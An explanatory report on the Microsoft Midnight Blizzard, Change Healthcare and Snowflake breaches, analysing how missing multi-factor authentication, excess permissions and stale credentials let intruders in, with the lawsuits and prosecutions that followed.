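A test account should not give access to anyone's mailbox, but this one did, through an application. Cloud applications, such as a calendar tool or a backup service, can have their own identities and permissions. Many use OAuth, a standard that lets a user or administrator grant an application access without giving it a password. Some permissions work when no user is signed in, so, as with service accounts, nobody is there to pass an MFA check.

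Midnight Blizzard used the test account to find and take over an old test application that had "elevated access to the Microsoft corporate environment". It then created malicious applications, used the old one to grant them a role that allows access to mailboxes, and collected the email through them. Any MFA on the executives' logins made no difference, because the intruders did not need to sign in as the executives.

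A test application had powerful permissions in a mail system that executives use every day, which is a production system in the ordinary sense. Microsoft used the term "corporate environment" and said in January that it had no evidence of access to "production systems", by which it probably meant the systems behind its products.

Microsoft has not explained why the application had such broad permissions. The security firm Splunk, in *Hunting M365 Invaders*, thought it likely that the application had them before the attack, and said excess permissions are a common problem. An engineer might, for example, give a trial application broad access to test a feature, then forget to remove the access when the trial ends.

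In its first statement, on 19 January, Microsoft (2024) said that the group had used the test account's permissions to reach corporate email, and that no vulnerability in its products or services had caused the attack. It did not mention the application. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had moved to a Microsoft competitor, disputed Microsoft's account of the cause. According to The Stack, he argued that the technique worked only on Microsoft's cloud identity and email services and that other companies had been breached through the same flaws. Both positions could be partly right, because the permission system may have worked as Microsoft designed it and still let an old test application grant access to executives' mail.

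### What the group took

Microsoft removed the group's access to the email accounts on or about 13 January, a day after detecting it, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to investors. By then the intrusion had lasted roughly six or seven weeks. Microsoft found the intruders by examining logs of how programs were reading mailboxes, using what it already knew about the group's habits.

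They copied emails and attached documents from what Microsoft called a "very small percentage" of its corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and employees in cybersecurity, legal and other departments. At first the group looked for information about Midnight Blizzard itself, presumably to learn how much Microsoft knew.

Microsoft (2024) described the scale differently in a letter that June to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), saying it had been generally aware in January that "a large volume of data had been accessed". Both descriptions can be true, since a few executives' mailboxes may hold years of correspondence. The SEC's staff had asked why Microsoft reported the attack under a heading for material incidents when it had found no material effect on its business. Microsoft answered that the investigation was still under way and that it had preferred to disclose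 promptly. It still did not expect a material effect on its finances.

### What the group did with the emails

Some customers had emailed passwords and other secrets to Microsoft, and Midnight Blizzard began trying them. In an update on 8 March, Microsoft (2024) said the group was using what it had stolen to gain, or try to gain, further access, and had got into some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. In January, the company had seen no evidence of access to source code. As of the March update, it still had no evidence that the group had compromised customer-facing systems hosted by Microsoft.

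After they were caught, the hackers increased some parts of the attack, such as password spraying, by as much as tenfold in February compared with January. Microsoft warned investors in an amended notice, *Form 8-K/A*, that further unauthorised access might occur.

The stolen mail included correspondence with US government agencies. *ED 24-02*, an emergency directive from the cybersecurity agency CISA, called this a "grave and unacceptable risk". CISA issued it to federal agencies on 2 April and made it public on 11 April. Agencies had to replace any credentials they knew or suspected the group had obtained. By 30 April they also had to check for misuse of the accounts that used those credentials and deactivate associated applications they no longer used. Every affected agency had to work out what its stolen emails contained.

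One victim was the Department of Veterans Affairs. The hackers found a set of its credentials in the stolen emails and used them around January to enter another test environment for one second, according to *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up in Russian-backed Microsoft hack* (Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick, 2024). The department's press secretary told Perez (2024), a reporter at Military Times, that the hackers were presumably checking whether the credentials worked, and that they had compromised no patient data.

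The department learned of the login in March and changed the credentials. If one set of credentials was enough to get in, this test environment probably lacked multi-factor authentication too, although the credentials may have belonged to a program rather than a person. Microsoft also notified the Peace Corps and the US Agency for Global Media, which runs government-funded news services abroad.

### Why a company that sells MFA had an account without it

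Microsoft sells MFA as part of Entra ID, its service for managing logins, and urges customers to use it, so it had the money, expertise and software to protect its own test account. The account probably lacked MFA because its tenant was old. Microsoft said that if the same team set up the tenant today, mandatory policy would ensure that it had MFA. A rule that takes effect when a team creates a tenant doesn't protect older tenants unless somebody goes back and applies it to them.

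Microsoft promised in January to apply its current standards to its old systems immediately, "even when these changes might cause disruption to existing business processes", which suggests that it had left those systems alone partly for fear of disruption. It is less clear whether Microsoft had forgotten the test tenant. Techzine's *Microsoft repeats lessons it hadn’t learned itself before Russian hack* described the tenant as "apparently" unknown to the company's security teams, but that was a journalist's inference.

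By September 2024, Microsoft had removed 5.75 million inactive tenants and 730,000 unused applications, according to *Securing our future* (2024), a progress report on the security programme it launched in November 2023, the month the attack began. Most of these may have been harmless, and Microsoft did not report how many had password-only logins or permissions to access other systems. But no security team can inspect millions of tenants by hand. Microsoft also introduced a system that gives new test tenants secure settings and a limited lifetime.

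The label "non-production" probably contributed to the breach. Companies sensibly give priority to systems that hold customer data or run the business, so a test tenant with no real data looks unimportant. But this tenant's importance depended on what its applications could access, which a list of the data stored there would not have shown. *Microsoft Entra Tenant Governance* (Dadzie, 2026) warns that attackers can move into production from unmanaged tenants, many of which may lack MFA. Dadzie, a Microsoft vice president, was announcing a product that finds such tenants, but Microsoft's own breach supports the warning.

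MFA coverage figures include only the accounts a company counts. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant MFA protected 99.97% of "user/device pairs" at the company in July 2026. A figure for production systems in 2023 would have left out the test account that Midnight Blizzard broke into. A cyber range copied from Microsoft's production network would also have left out that account, along with the application through which the group reached the mail system.

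### What MFA on the account would have changed

MFA would probably have stopped this login. The group had guessed a password, and nothing in Microsoft's description of the breach suggests that it had also obtained anyone's phone or security key. But if the real user of an old account never enrols a phone, an intruder who guesses the password may be able to enrol one instead. Administrators avoid this by deleting the account or by controlling who can enrol a device.

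It is much less certain that MFA on one account would have kept Midnight Blizzard out of Microsoft. Suppose the company had 50 neglected accounts and the group had an independent 2% chance of opening each. Its chance of opening at least one would be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 63.6%

With MFA on one of the 50, and assuming that MFA always works, the chance falls only to 62.8%. The numbers are invented, but protecting a single account does little to stop a patient attacker who can try them all, so the defender has to protect nearly all of them. The group looks for unprotected accounts. It gets into cloud systems mainly through inactive accounts and automated system accounts, according to *Russian Cyber Actors Target Cloud-Hosted Infrastructure* (2024), a notice from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency.

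If every account had required MFA, the group would have had to use other methods. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists stolen cloud tokens and repeated MFA prompts among them. HC3's *New Spear Phishing Campaign by Midnight Blizzard* (2024), a note from the US health department, reports that the group was sending targeted phishing emails to organisations around the world in October 2024. These methods can work, but most need a stolen token or a real user's mistake, and they give defenders more chances to notice the attack.

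Tighter permissions would have helped even after the group guessed the password. If the old application had had no access to the corporate environment, the group would have been inside a test tenant and would have had to find another way to the mail system. Microsoft (2026) described an attack in May in which a different intruder tried to keep access by adding credentials to an application's identity, but lacked the permissions to do so. The intruder then took over three more user accounts by tricking people, and stole files.

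## The Citrix portal at Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare passes insurance claims and payments between doctors, hospitals, pharmacies and insurers across the United States. It handles about 15 billion transactions a year. On 12 February 2024 an intruder signed in to its Citrix portal, which required only a password. Nine days later ransomware encrypted Change's systems, and its owner, UnitedHealth Group (UHG), took the whole platform offline. The company estimates that the breach affected about 192.7 million people.

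In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), UHG's chief executive at the time told senators the date of the login and acknowledged that the intruder used compromised credentials and that the portal had no MFA. Most of what is known about the intruder's next steps comes from parties suing the company. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024) sets out the state's allegations, and patients and healthcare providers are suing in a federal class action. Their accounts agree closely, but they may not be independent, because in places they use almost the same words.

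### From a Telegram post to ransomware

Nebraska alleges that on about 11 February somebody posted a customer-support employee's username and password in a Telegram group that advertises stolen credentials. The patients allege the same but say it is unclear how the credentials got there, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* on their claims. The employee's basic account opened a virtual desktop with the applications needed for the job and had no administrator rights.

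The intruder allegedly used that password the next day, so Change had very little time to react. If Change had made staff change their passwords every 90 days, the chance of a scheduled change falling in that one day would have been 1 in 90, or about 1%. The chance would have been higher if the thief had held the password for weeks before posting it.

According to Nebraska, the intruder used the support account to break into the server that hosted SelectRX, Change's application for managing medication, and then created new accounts with administrator powers. The patients allege that the intruder used those accounts to install malware and backdoors, hidden ways to return if Change blocked the original route. By then, resetting the support employee's password would no longer have been enough to remove the intruder.

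UnitedHealth Group's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*, written answers to senators after the hearing, confirm that the intruder also reached Change's Active Directory server through privilege escalation (turning limited access into more powerful access). Anyone who controls that server can typically create accounts and reset passwords across the network. The company did not name the escalation technique. In October 2024 the Senate Finance Committee's chairman, Wyden (2024), asked for it again and complained that earlier answers had been unsatisfactory.

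UHG dates the theft of health data to 17–20 February, which means the intruder was inside for about five days before it began. The HIPAA Journal gives the same dates for the intruder's access to Change's systems, but Witty testified that the first login was earlier, so the dates probably cover only the theft.

The ransomware struck on the morning of 21 February. It infected computers running Windows and ESXi. ESXi runs many virtual servers on one physical machine, so encrypting that machine can disable all of them. UHG did not yet know how the intruder had got in, and it cut its connections to Change's data centres. Nebraska and the federal plaintiffs allege that nobody at the company noticed the intruder until that day. UHG told investors that it suspected someone associated with a foreign state. About five days later, the criminal group BlackCat, also called ALPHV, claimed responsibility.

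### The ransom and the stolen records

BlackCat ran its ransomware as a service, as DarkSide had done in the Colonial attack. After US authorities seized some of its computers and websites in December 2023, the group reportedly vowed to retaliate by attacking American healthcare companies.

Witty told a House subcommittee that UHG paid $22 million in bitcoin, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned*. Nebraska dates the payment to about 3 March. Witty said the decision was his own and one of the hardest he had ever made. He could not assure the subcommittee that the hackers had kept no copies of the data.

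The payment did not end the extortion. BlackCat kept the money and did not pay the partner who had carried out the attack, according to NetSec.news' *190 Million Healthcare Records Compromised in Change Healthcare Cyberattack*. A second group, RansomHub, then demanded money, and the plaintiffs allege that it holds four terabytes of the stolen data. UHG said in May 2024 that 22 screenshots, allegedly of stolen files, had been on the dark web for about a week and that it knew of no further publication.

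Estimates of the number of victims rose for months. Witty guessed in May 2024 that "maybe a third" of Americans were affected. By October the company had sent about 100 million notices, and the HIPAA Journal gives the company's final estimate as 192.7 million, more than half the US population. The data varied by person and could include Social Security numbers, diagnosis and treatment codes, and payment details. UHG said at first that it had seen no evidence that doctors' charts or full medical histories were stolen, but the plaintiffs allege that the theft included medical records.

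The outage stopped pharmacies from checking patients' insurance and hospitals from submitting claims or receiving payment for them. Nebraska cites an American Hospital Association survey of about 1,000 hospitals, in which 74% reported direct effects on patient care. Witty testified that 99% of the affected pharmacies could process claims again by 7 March, but Change's payment processing had recovered to only about 86% of its earlier level by 1 May. UHG lent money to providers that had run short, and the providers put the total at nearly $9 billion.

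### Why the portal had no MFA

UHG and Change both had policies requiring MFA on internet-facing applications. A senator asked whether the server had violated the policy or whether the policy made an exception for old servers. UHG did not say which. It answered that the server was an old system from Change, which UHG had acquired in late 2022, and that its team "was working to bring this server up to UHG's standards".

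This explains why the server might have started out without MFA, but not why it still had none about 16 months after the acquisition. Witty told the House subcommittee that the company was still investigating why "this particular server" lacked it. When Wyden asked whether he had personally known, Witty replied "Absolutely not", according to SC Magazine's *Senators grill UnitedHealth CEO on Change Healthcare cyberattack*.

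UHG's written answer suggests that somebody knew about the server, since a team would have to know about a machine to upgrade it. If so, the case differs from Colonial's forgotten VPN. The company may have listed the portal among systems to fix and not reached it in time. Or the team may have been upgrading Change's servers in general without noticing that this one lacked MFA.

Witty said that UHG could not verify Change's security practices before the purchase, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice*. That is plausible, because a seller may not let a possible buyer test its systems. After the purchase, however, UHG could have signed in to the portal with an ordinary staff account and found within a few minutes that it did not require multi-factor authentication.

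Fixing everything else would have taken much longer. Witty described Change as a 40-year-old company with "many different technology generations within it", and Nebraska cites his testimony that parts of its claims and payment systems were up to 40 years old. Changing how staff log in to such systems risks interrupting payments to hospitals. But the portal was the part that strangers could reach from the internet, which was a good reason to fix it first and the older machines behind it later.

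A lack of money or expertise does not seem to have been the main obstacle. UHG reported that its security programme had more than 1,300 people, a hundred times Medibank's 13, and spent about $300 million a year. Change's own staff had published articles advising healthcare organisations on security. Witty called Change's practices "very typical" of small and medium-sized healthcare organisations. He offered no figures and had an interest in making the failure look ordinary. But if he was right, many smaller organisations have similar gaps and far less money to close them.

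Audits did not fix the missing MFA either. Some of Change's systems were certified under HITRUST, a security framework widely used in American healthcare. Senators asked whether the audits behind those certificates had identified the missing MFA. UHG described the framework and said that outside and internal reviewers had regularly assessed both companies, but did not answer the question. In his October letter, Wyden asked whether any auditor had reviewed the server before the attack. A certificate that covers "certain" systems, as UHG put it, may be accurate without covering the one an intruder uses.

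### The other defences allegedly missing

The plaintiffs allege that Change also lacked several defences inside the network. Nebraska added to its list in an amended complaint, which the District Court of Lancaster County, Nebraska, summarised in its *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2025). None of these allegations has gone to trial.

Nebraska alleges that Change had not properly divided its network into segments, which let the hacker move freely between its systems. Witty testified that the attack never spread from Change to the rest of UHG, which he credited to the quick disconnection. The unfinished merger of the two companies' systems may also have helped, since it would have left fewer connections for the ransomware to spread through.

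The amended complaint alleges that staff widely reused passwords across domains (separately managed groups of accounts and computers) and that the company stored passwords in plain text. The court's summary does not connect either practice to a particular step of the intrusion.

The patients argue that if Change had given each user only the access the job required, the intruder could not have used a support employee's credentials to create an administrator account. But Nebraska describes the employee's account as already limited to specific applications. The weakness may have been less the employee's permissions than how easily an intruder could get from the virtual desktop to the server behind it.

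The plaintiffs allege that Change Healthcare's monitoring was too weak to detect the intruder. They argue that it should have flagged new software, commands reserved for administrators and the copying of terabytes of data. At Medibank, by contrast, security software allegedly raised alerts that nobody acted on.

The last of these may have been harder to spot than it sounds. If RansomHub did have four terabytes, and the thieves copied it evenly over four days, they moved one terabyte a day:

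10¹² bytes ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 11.6 megabytes per second

That is about a hundred times the average daily rate at Medibank, but many home internet connections are fast enough for it. Change was handling an average of about 475 transactions per second, so the volume alone might not have stood out. An unfamiliar destination for the data, or a new administrator account that no one at the company had requested, would probably have been a better clue.

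The federal plaintiffs allege that Change did not encrypt the data it stored. Encryption protects files well if a thief steals a disk, but it often does less against an intruder with administrator rights, because the systems decrypt data for anyone they treat as an authorised user.

Nebraska alleges that Change had not isolated its backup systems, so the hacker could disable them along with the main ones. UHG replied that critical services had duplicates on other servers and in other data centres, and that it did restore services from backups made before the attack. Both accounts could be true. A duplicate server protects against a broken machine or a power cut, but an intruder with administrator rights on both servers can encrypt both. Even if a copy of the data survives, the company may have no safe system to load it onto. UHG built a new environment first, replaced thousands of laptops,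 and had at least two outside vendors scan each service before returning it to use.

### How much MFA alone would have prevented

As at Microsoft, MFA would probably have stopped the login on 12 February and everything that followed from it, because the intruder apparently had only a password. Witty said the criminals moved through the network "in more sophisticated ways" once inside.

It is less certain that MFA would have kept BlackCat out for good. Unlike the disused account at Colonial, this one belonged to a working employee whom an attacker could try to trick. Roll Call cites a report that BlackCat's partners posed as IT technicians and help-desk staff to get credentials from employees, and the same trick can get a one-time code. But the plaintiffs allege that the group typically looks for systems without MFA, so a partner asked for a code might have tried another company instead.

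MFA reduces the chance that an intruder gets in, whereas segmentation, monitoring and isolated backups mainly reduce the damage afterwards. The two effects multiply:

expected loss = chance of entry × loss after entry

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 10% chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $1 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. MFA that cuts the chance by 90% reduces the expected loss to $10 million. Internal defences that cut the damage by 90% reduce it by the same amount, and the two together reduce it to $1 million. But a break-in still costs $1 billion if the company has only MFA, compared with $100 million if it has internal defences. The size of that loss matters more than the average when much of a country's healthcare depends on the company.

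The internal defences would also have differed in which harms they prevented. A second *Memorandum Opinion and Order* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota records the providers' argument that segmentation or separate backups would have made the shutdown unnecessary. That seems too confident, since UHG disconnected Change before it knew where the attack had started, much as Colonial shut its pipeline. Isolated backup systems might well have shortened the outage, but they would not have protected the patients whose records had already been stolen. Quick detection during the five days before the theft could have prevented both the theft and the outage.

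### What the 2025 rulings decided

UHG and the other defendants asked the courts in Nebraska and Minnesota to dismiss the claims before trial. When deciding such a motion, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in their favour, and asks whether the law would then give them a claim. The judge does not hear witnesses or decide what happened, so a ruling that repeats the allegation that someone posted the password on Telegram is not a finding that anyone did.

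On 10 November 2025 the Nebraska court refused to dismiss the state's case. The defendants had relied on an exemption in Nebraska's consumer law for conduct that another regulator already covers, in this case under HIPAA, the federal health privacy and security law. The court thought that 13 of the alleged security failures appeared to be exempt. But it let the consumer claims continue because the state had listed 16 other failures without relying on federal law, and had also accused the companies of misleading the public and notifying victims late.

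The federal judge, Donovan Frank, issued separate rulings for patients and providers on 19 December. He let the patients' negligence claims and two claims under Minnesota statutes proceed, but dismissed their claims for breach of contract and unjust enrichment. UHG argued that paying the ransom had removed the risk to patients. Frank disagreed, because the payment did not guarantee that the criminals had given up the data. Most of the patient ruling covers only three patients from Minnesota, because the lawyers had fully argued only that state's law.

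Frank let more of the providers' claims proceed, including those for negligence, breach of contract and misleading statements about security. He dismissed their request for an order requiring better security, partly because they had described weaknesses that existed at the time of the attack but had not alleged that these remained.

The MFA policy may hurt UHG in court. Frank found it plausible that a company acts unfairly if it violates its own policies by failing to provide reasonable security. Some customers' contracts may also have required MFA. Indiana University Health, a hospital system that sued in February 2026, alleges that its agreements required two-factor authentication and claims more than $66 million in costs and losses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IU Health, Tampa General sue Change Healthcare over 2024 cyberattack fallout*.

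### The lawsuits and the federal investigation in 2026

The federal litigation has grown since those rulings. In a letter to state judges on 29 May, Frank (2026) counted 133 federal cases and 53 in state courts. The HIPAA Journal later put the federal total at more than 150. In June, *Pretrial Order No. 34* (Frank, 2026) put insurers' complaints on a hearing agenda, along with a possible third group of claims alongside those of patients and providers. *Pretrial Order No. 27* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) set a March deadline for lawyers to finish their arguments about other states' laws.

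The two sides have been exchanging documents and questioning witnesses. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Pretrial Order No. 24* (2026) set a deadline of 2 November 2026 for this stage. The plaintiffs have until 5 January 2027 to ask permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected. Arguments on that request run until April, and the parties have up to 150 days after the decision to seek judgment without a trial. A trial before late 2027 therefore looks unlikely. The court has also arranged for the lawyers to discuss a settlement, which could end the case without any findings about the portal.

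The evidence includes the stolen files, which are so sensitive that the court approved special security rules for handling them. A cybersecurity expert checked those rules before the court approved them. Audit reports and internal emails may better explain why MFA was missing, if they ever become public.

Nebraska still has to prove its allegations. It now says nearly 900,000 residents were affected, up from about 575,000 in its first complaint.

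The Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA at the US health department (HHS), opened an investigation before Change had formally reported the breach. NetSec.news noted that the office had not published any findings, and no outcome appears to have become public since. The office has closed other ransomware cases. On 29 July 2026, HHS (2026) announced its 21st ransomware enforcement action, a settlement with OSF Healthcare System in Illinois.

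## Stolen passwords and Snowflake customer accounts, 2024

Snowflake is an American company whose cloud service stores and analyses large volumes of data for other businesses. In spring 2024 a small group of criminals used stolen usernames and passwords to sign in to more than 100 of its customers' accounts, which did not require MFA. They copied the data and demanded money to keep it private. Victims included AT&T, Ticketmaster and the Spanish bank Santander.

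Unlike the intruders at Colonial, Medibank, Microsoft and Change Healthcare, who each broke into one company, the Snowflake thieves used the same method against multiple customers of a single service. The case therefore provides a rare count of both the organisations affected and those that might have been.

Mandiant, the firm that had investigated the Colonial breach, published the main technical report on 10 June 2024 and named the group UNC5537. Mandiant was helping Snowflake respond to the attacks, so it was not neutral about who was at fault. However, one of the thieves has since pleaded guilty, and the main facts are not in serious dispute.

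### What a customer account holds

Each Snowflake customer has an "instance", an online storage space that only users authorised by the customer should be able to open, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of two alleged members of the group. Permissions determine which parts of the instance each user can see. A phone company might store call records in its instance for analysts to search, and a retailer might store its customer list.

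Anyone on the internet could try to sign in to the Snowflake customer accounts, as with a remote-access portal, but the data was directly behind the login. At Medibank, the intruder allegedly had to get from the VPN to the customer database. A thief with the password of a Snowflake user who had broad permissions could start copying data at once and was almost certain to succeed. A cyber range that starts the attacker on an office computer, several machines away from the target, tests skills that the group behind the Snowflake thefts hardly needed.

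The data was stored on Snowflake's servers, but the thieves had signed in as customers' users and could see only what those users could see. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Mandiant said no breach of Snowflake's own systems had caused the attacks. Snowflake denied any vulnerability or misconfiguration in its products.

In a joint statement with the security firms Mandiant and CrowdStrike, Snowflake acknowledged that an intruder had obtained a former employee's personal credentials and accessed demo accounts. The company said these held no sensitive data, according to TechTarget. Prosecutors alleged more broadly that the two men entered the "protected computer networks" of an unnamed software provider, evidently Snowflake, between about 17 April and 24 May 2024, and ran searches in its own instance. Both descriptions may refer to the same episode, though prosecutors have not said so. Prosecutors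 allege that the men used stolen credentials for the customers' instances, and do not allege that they reached customers' data through the provider's systems.

### From infostealer logs to ransom demands

The passwords came mostly from infostealer malware on computers that Snowflake did not own, according to iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*. SecurityWeek lists six families of this malware and reports that some infected computers belonged to contractors who also used them for personal activities. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* points out that one contractor's computer can hold passwords for several clients. Criminals can search infostealer logs for specific types of credentials, such as Snowflake logins. Mandiant found hundreds of customer Snowflake credentials that infostealers had exposed since 2020, according to The Stack's *Mandiant confirms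 165 Snowflake breach victims*.

Prosecutors allege that the two men were inside at least three customers' instances by about 14 April 2024. They allegedly used a program to search an instance for organisation names, user roles and internet addresses, which would have helped them decide what to copy, and then downloaded terabytes of data. They allegedly began taking about 50 billion call and text records from one telecommunications company on the day of the first known login. By comparison, about five days passed between the login and the theft at Change Healthcare.

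Mandiant got its first clue in April from stolen database records, which it later traced to a customer's Snowflake instance, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Snowflake said it became aware of the malicious activity on 23 May, 39 days after the first logins described in the indictment, and it disclosed the attacks on 30 May.

The break-ins continued after Snowflake knew about them. According to the indictment, one of the men had access to a healthcare company's instance from about 24 May to 1 June, two days after the public announcement. Mandiant and Snowflake were notifying customers who might be at risk, but a stolen password kept working until somebody changed it or restricted the login.

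The group contacted victims through intermediaries and threatened to sell or publish their data. The telecommunications company allegedly received a demand on 17 May, checked links to copies of its stolen records, and paid. From August, the group demanded more. At least three victims paid a total of 36 bitcoin, worth about $2.5 million at the time. Prosecutors do not allege that the group encrypted anything, so backups would not have helped the victims.

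### The three controls the victims lacked

Mandiant wrote that the campaign was "not the result of any particularly novel or sophisticated tool, technique, or procedure". The affected instances did not require MFA or have network allow lists, and many of the passwords had gone unchanged for years.

An allow list contains the internet addresses from which a customer accepts logins, such as those of its offices and its VPN. The group allegedly leased servers and addresses around the world, and a customer with an allow list would have rejected logins from them even with the right password. Allow lists are harder to evade than lists of known bad addresses. Midnight Blizzard evaded lists of bad addresses at Microsoft by using ordinary home connections, but a stranger's home connection would not be on a company's allow list. The drawback is that staff and contractors who work from changing locations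 must first connect through an approved network.

Any one of these controls could have stopped many of the logins. The victims lacked them, but that is little evidence of how many of Snowflake's other customers also lacked them. The group's method worked only where the password was still valid, the account had no MFA and the customer accepted logins from anywhere, so investigators who looked only at successful break-ins would have found all three weaknesses together even if the combination was rare.

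### Passwords that still worked years later

The oldest stolen password came from an infostealer infection in November 2020, according to Dark Reading's *Snowflake Cloud Accounts Felled by Rampant Credential Issues*. It still opened a Snowflake account in 2024, about three and a half years later. Criminals often share infostealer logs openly as well as selling them, so a stolen password can circulate indefinitely.

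At least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had credentials with a record of earlier exposure. Customers who searched criminal markets for their own passwords might have found these leaks before the group used them. The customers may not have known about the leaks, and the remaining accounts may also have had exposed passwords, since Mandiant could have missed some of the logs in circulation.

Old passwords accumulate. If a company's staff lose passwords at a steady rate, the number that thieves can use at any moment is

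usable stolen passwords = thefts per year × average years each stays valid

Suppose infostealers take ten of a company's passwords a year. If each stays valid for four years, thieves have 40 working passwords at any time. If staff change every password once a year, a stolen one works for six months on average, and the number falls to five.

People who are forced to change a password tend to pick a small variation on the old one, and malware still on the computer will copy the new one. Forced changes also do little against a thief who acts as quickly as the one at Change Healthcare. Changing a password as soon as it turns up in a log is more targeted, but the company has to find it before a criminal tries it, which MFA does not require.

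### What 165 out of 9,820 measures

Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that they might be exposed. Snowflake had more than 9,820 customers at the time, according to CyberMaterial, which gives

165 ÷ 9,820 ≈ 1.7%

The figure of 165 has since changed meaning. In June 2024, Carmakal, Mandiant's technology chief, said the group had accessed "over 100" customers' tenants, or about 1% of the total. News reports soon began using 165 for actual victims. *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* (Pernet, 2024), for example, said the group had taken data from about 165 organisations. *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Breaches Affecting at Least 100 Million People* (The Hacker News, 2026) noted that prosecutors now also use 165 for customers the group actually compromised, though an official quoted in the prosecutors' announcement put the number at over 150. The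 original indictment referred to at least 10. Investigators may have confirmed more break-ins over two years, so the larger number could well be right.

If it is, 1.7% is the share of one provider's customers that one group broke into during a single campaign. It is not the share with password-only logins. To become a victim, a customer needed a working password in the group's hands as well as a login without further defences:

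share broken into = share with a working stolen password × share of those with an open login

The result would be 1.7% if the group had working passwords for 2% of customers and 85% of those customers allowed password-only logins, or if it had working passwords for 17% and only 10% of those allowed them. Password-only access could therefore have been either normal or quite unusual among Snowflake's customers.

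The true exposure was probably higher than 1.7%. Some customers without multi-factor authentication would have escaped because no infostealer had infected their staff's computers, or because the group had not yet targeted them. But Snowflake's customers are not typical of organisations in general. They have enough data to pay for a specialised service, and a business with many users has more passwords that could be stolen.

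The 1.7% figure is also not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The thieves apparently started with stolen passwords and tried the accounts those passwords belonged to, so their success rate per customer tried may have been much higher. Someone without passwords who picked Snowflake customers at random would have succeeded much less often than the thieves did.

### What AT&T, Ticketmaster and Santander lost

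AT&T confirmed in July 2024 that thieves had taken call and text records from 1 May to 31 October 2022 for nearly all its mobile customers, more than 100 million people. The records showed which numbers customers had contacted, but not the content of calls or messages. If AT&T is the telecommunications company in the indictment, as seems almost certain, the 50 billion records would be up to 500 per customer, or nearly three a day.

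AT&T paid the group about $370,000 in bitcoin, according to Krebs on Security's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026). The threats continued after the payment, as they had at Change Healthcare, and one of the thieves later posted what he claimed were the call logs of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

Ticketmaster is probably the unnamed "major entertainment company" in the indictment. On 27 May 2024, someone offered data on hundreds of millions of that company's customers for sale on a criminal forum, with samples that included account numbers and home addresses.

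Less is public about Santander's losses. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* and CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies ‘potentially exposed’ in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says* name the bank as a victim. The indictment describes the theft of payroll records and Social Security numbers from a large European company with staff in the United States. Santander fits that description, but so do many other companies.

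US authorities put the victim companies' losses at more than $9.5 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Canadian Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Snowflake Extortion Campaign* (2026). That is less than half the ransom UnitedHealth Group paid after the attack on Change Healthcare, even though the Snowflake thieves hit far more companies. One reason may be that the Snowflake victims could keep operating. The total also excludes any losses to the 100 million or more people whose records the group stole.

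### The criminal cases

Connor Moucka, a Canadian, was arrested in October 2024 and extradited to the United States in July 2025. He first pleaded not guilty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Connor Riley Moucka and John Erin Binns* (2025). On 5 August 2026 he pleaded guilty to charges including computer fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (2026) reports that he admitted stealing the AT&T records. He personally made at least $495,000.

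Moucka faces at least two years in prison for identity theft and up to 30 more on the other counts. The court set his sentencing for 27 October 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts*), but no sentence appears to be public.

John Binns, an American living in Turkey, still faces charges, which remain unproven. He was not in US custody as of 4 August 2026. US authorities also want him over a 2021 breach at T-Mobile that exposed the data of at least 76 million customers.

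A third man, Cameron Wagenius, who was a US soldier stationed in South Korea at the time, posted the supposed Trump and Harris call logs. He pleaded guilty in a related case, and in September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison and ordered him to pay $294,978 to victims.

### Who should have required MFA

Snowflake's security chief said the campaign targeted users with single-factor authentication, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Breach Debrief*. On this view the customers were responsible, because they decided who had an account and what each user could see, and they could have turned MFA on. Under what cloud companies call the "shared responsibility model", the provider secures the service and customers secure their use of it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report Executive Edition* (2025) warns that organisations do not fully understand this model, so some risks go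 unmanaged and attackers exploit them.

Snowflake can be faulted for leaving MFA optional on a service built to hold large amounts of sensitive data. After the thefts, it said it was "developing a plan to require" customers to adopt stronger controls, which implies it had not required them before. Customers' administrators reportedly could not require MFA for all their users within Snowflake either, although a company could enforce it by having staff sign in through its own central login system.

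If each user has to opt in, gaps are almost inevitable. Suppose a customer has 200 users and each has an independent 98% chance of turning MFA on. The chance that all of them do is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%

An administrator could get the last few users to turn on multi-factor authentication, but would have to do so again whenever somebody joined. If Snowflake required it, the rule would cover every user at every customer.

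Snowflake was also better placed than any customer to notice a pattern, because it could in principle see the same tool or internet address appear at dozens of companies, while each customer would see only an odd login to its own account. But Snowflake could not easily tell which accounts belonged to people and which belonged to programs that would stop working if it required a code. Either Snowflake or its customers could have prevented most of these thefts, but Snowflake could have done it with one policy change, while customers would have had to make thousands of separate decisions. This is a strong argument for making MFA the default.

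### The slow move to compulsory MFA

Snowflake has largely accepted that argument. According to a Snowflake announcement, it made MFA the default for people with password logins on accounts created from October 2024, and it promised to block all password-only sign-ins by November 2025. The promise was part of its commitment to CISA's security pledge. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan had three phases, beginning with people whose employers had not set their own login policy.

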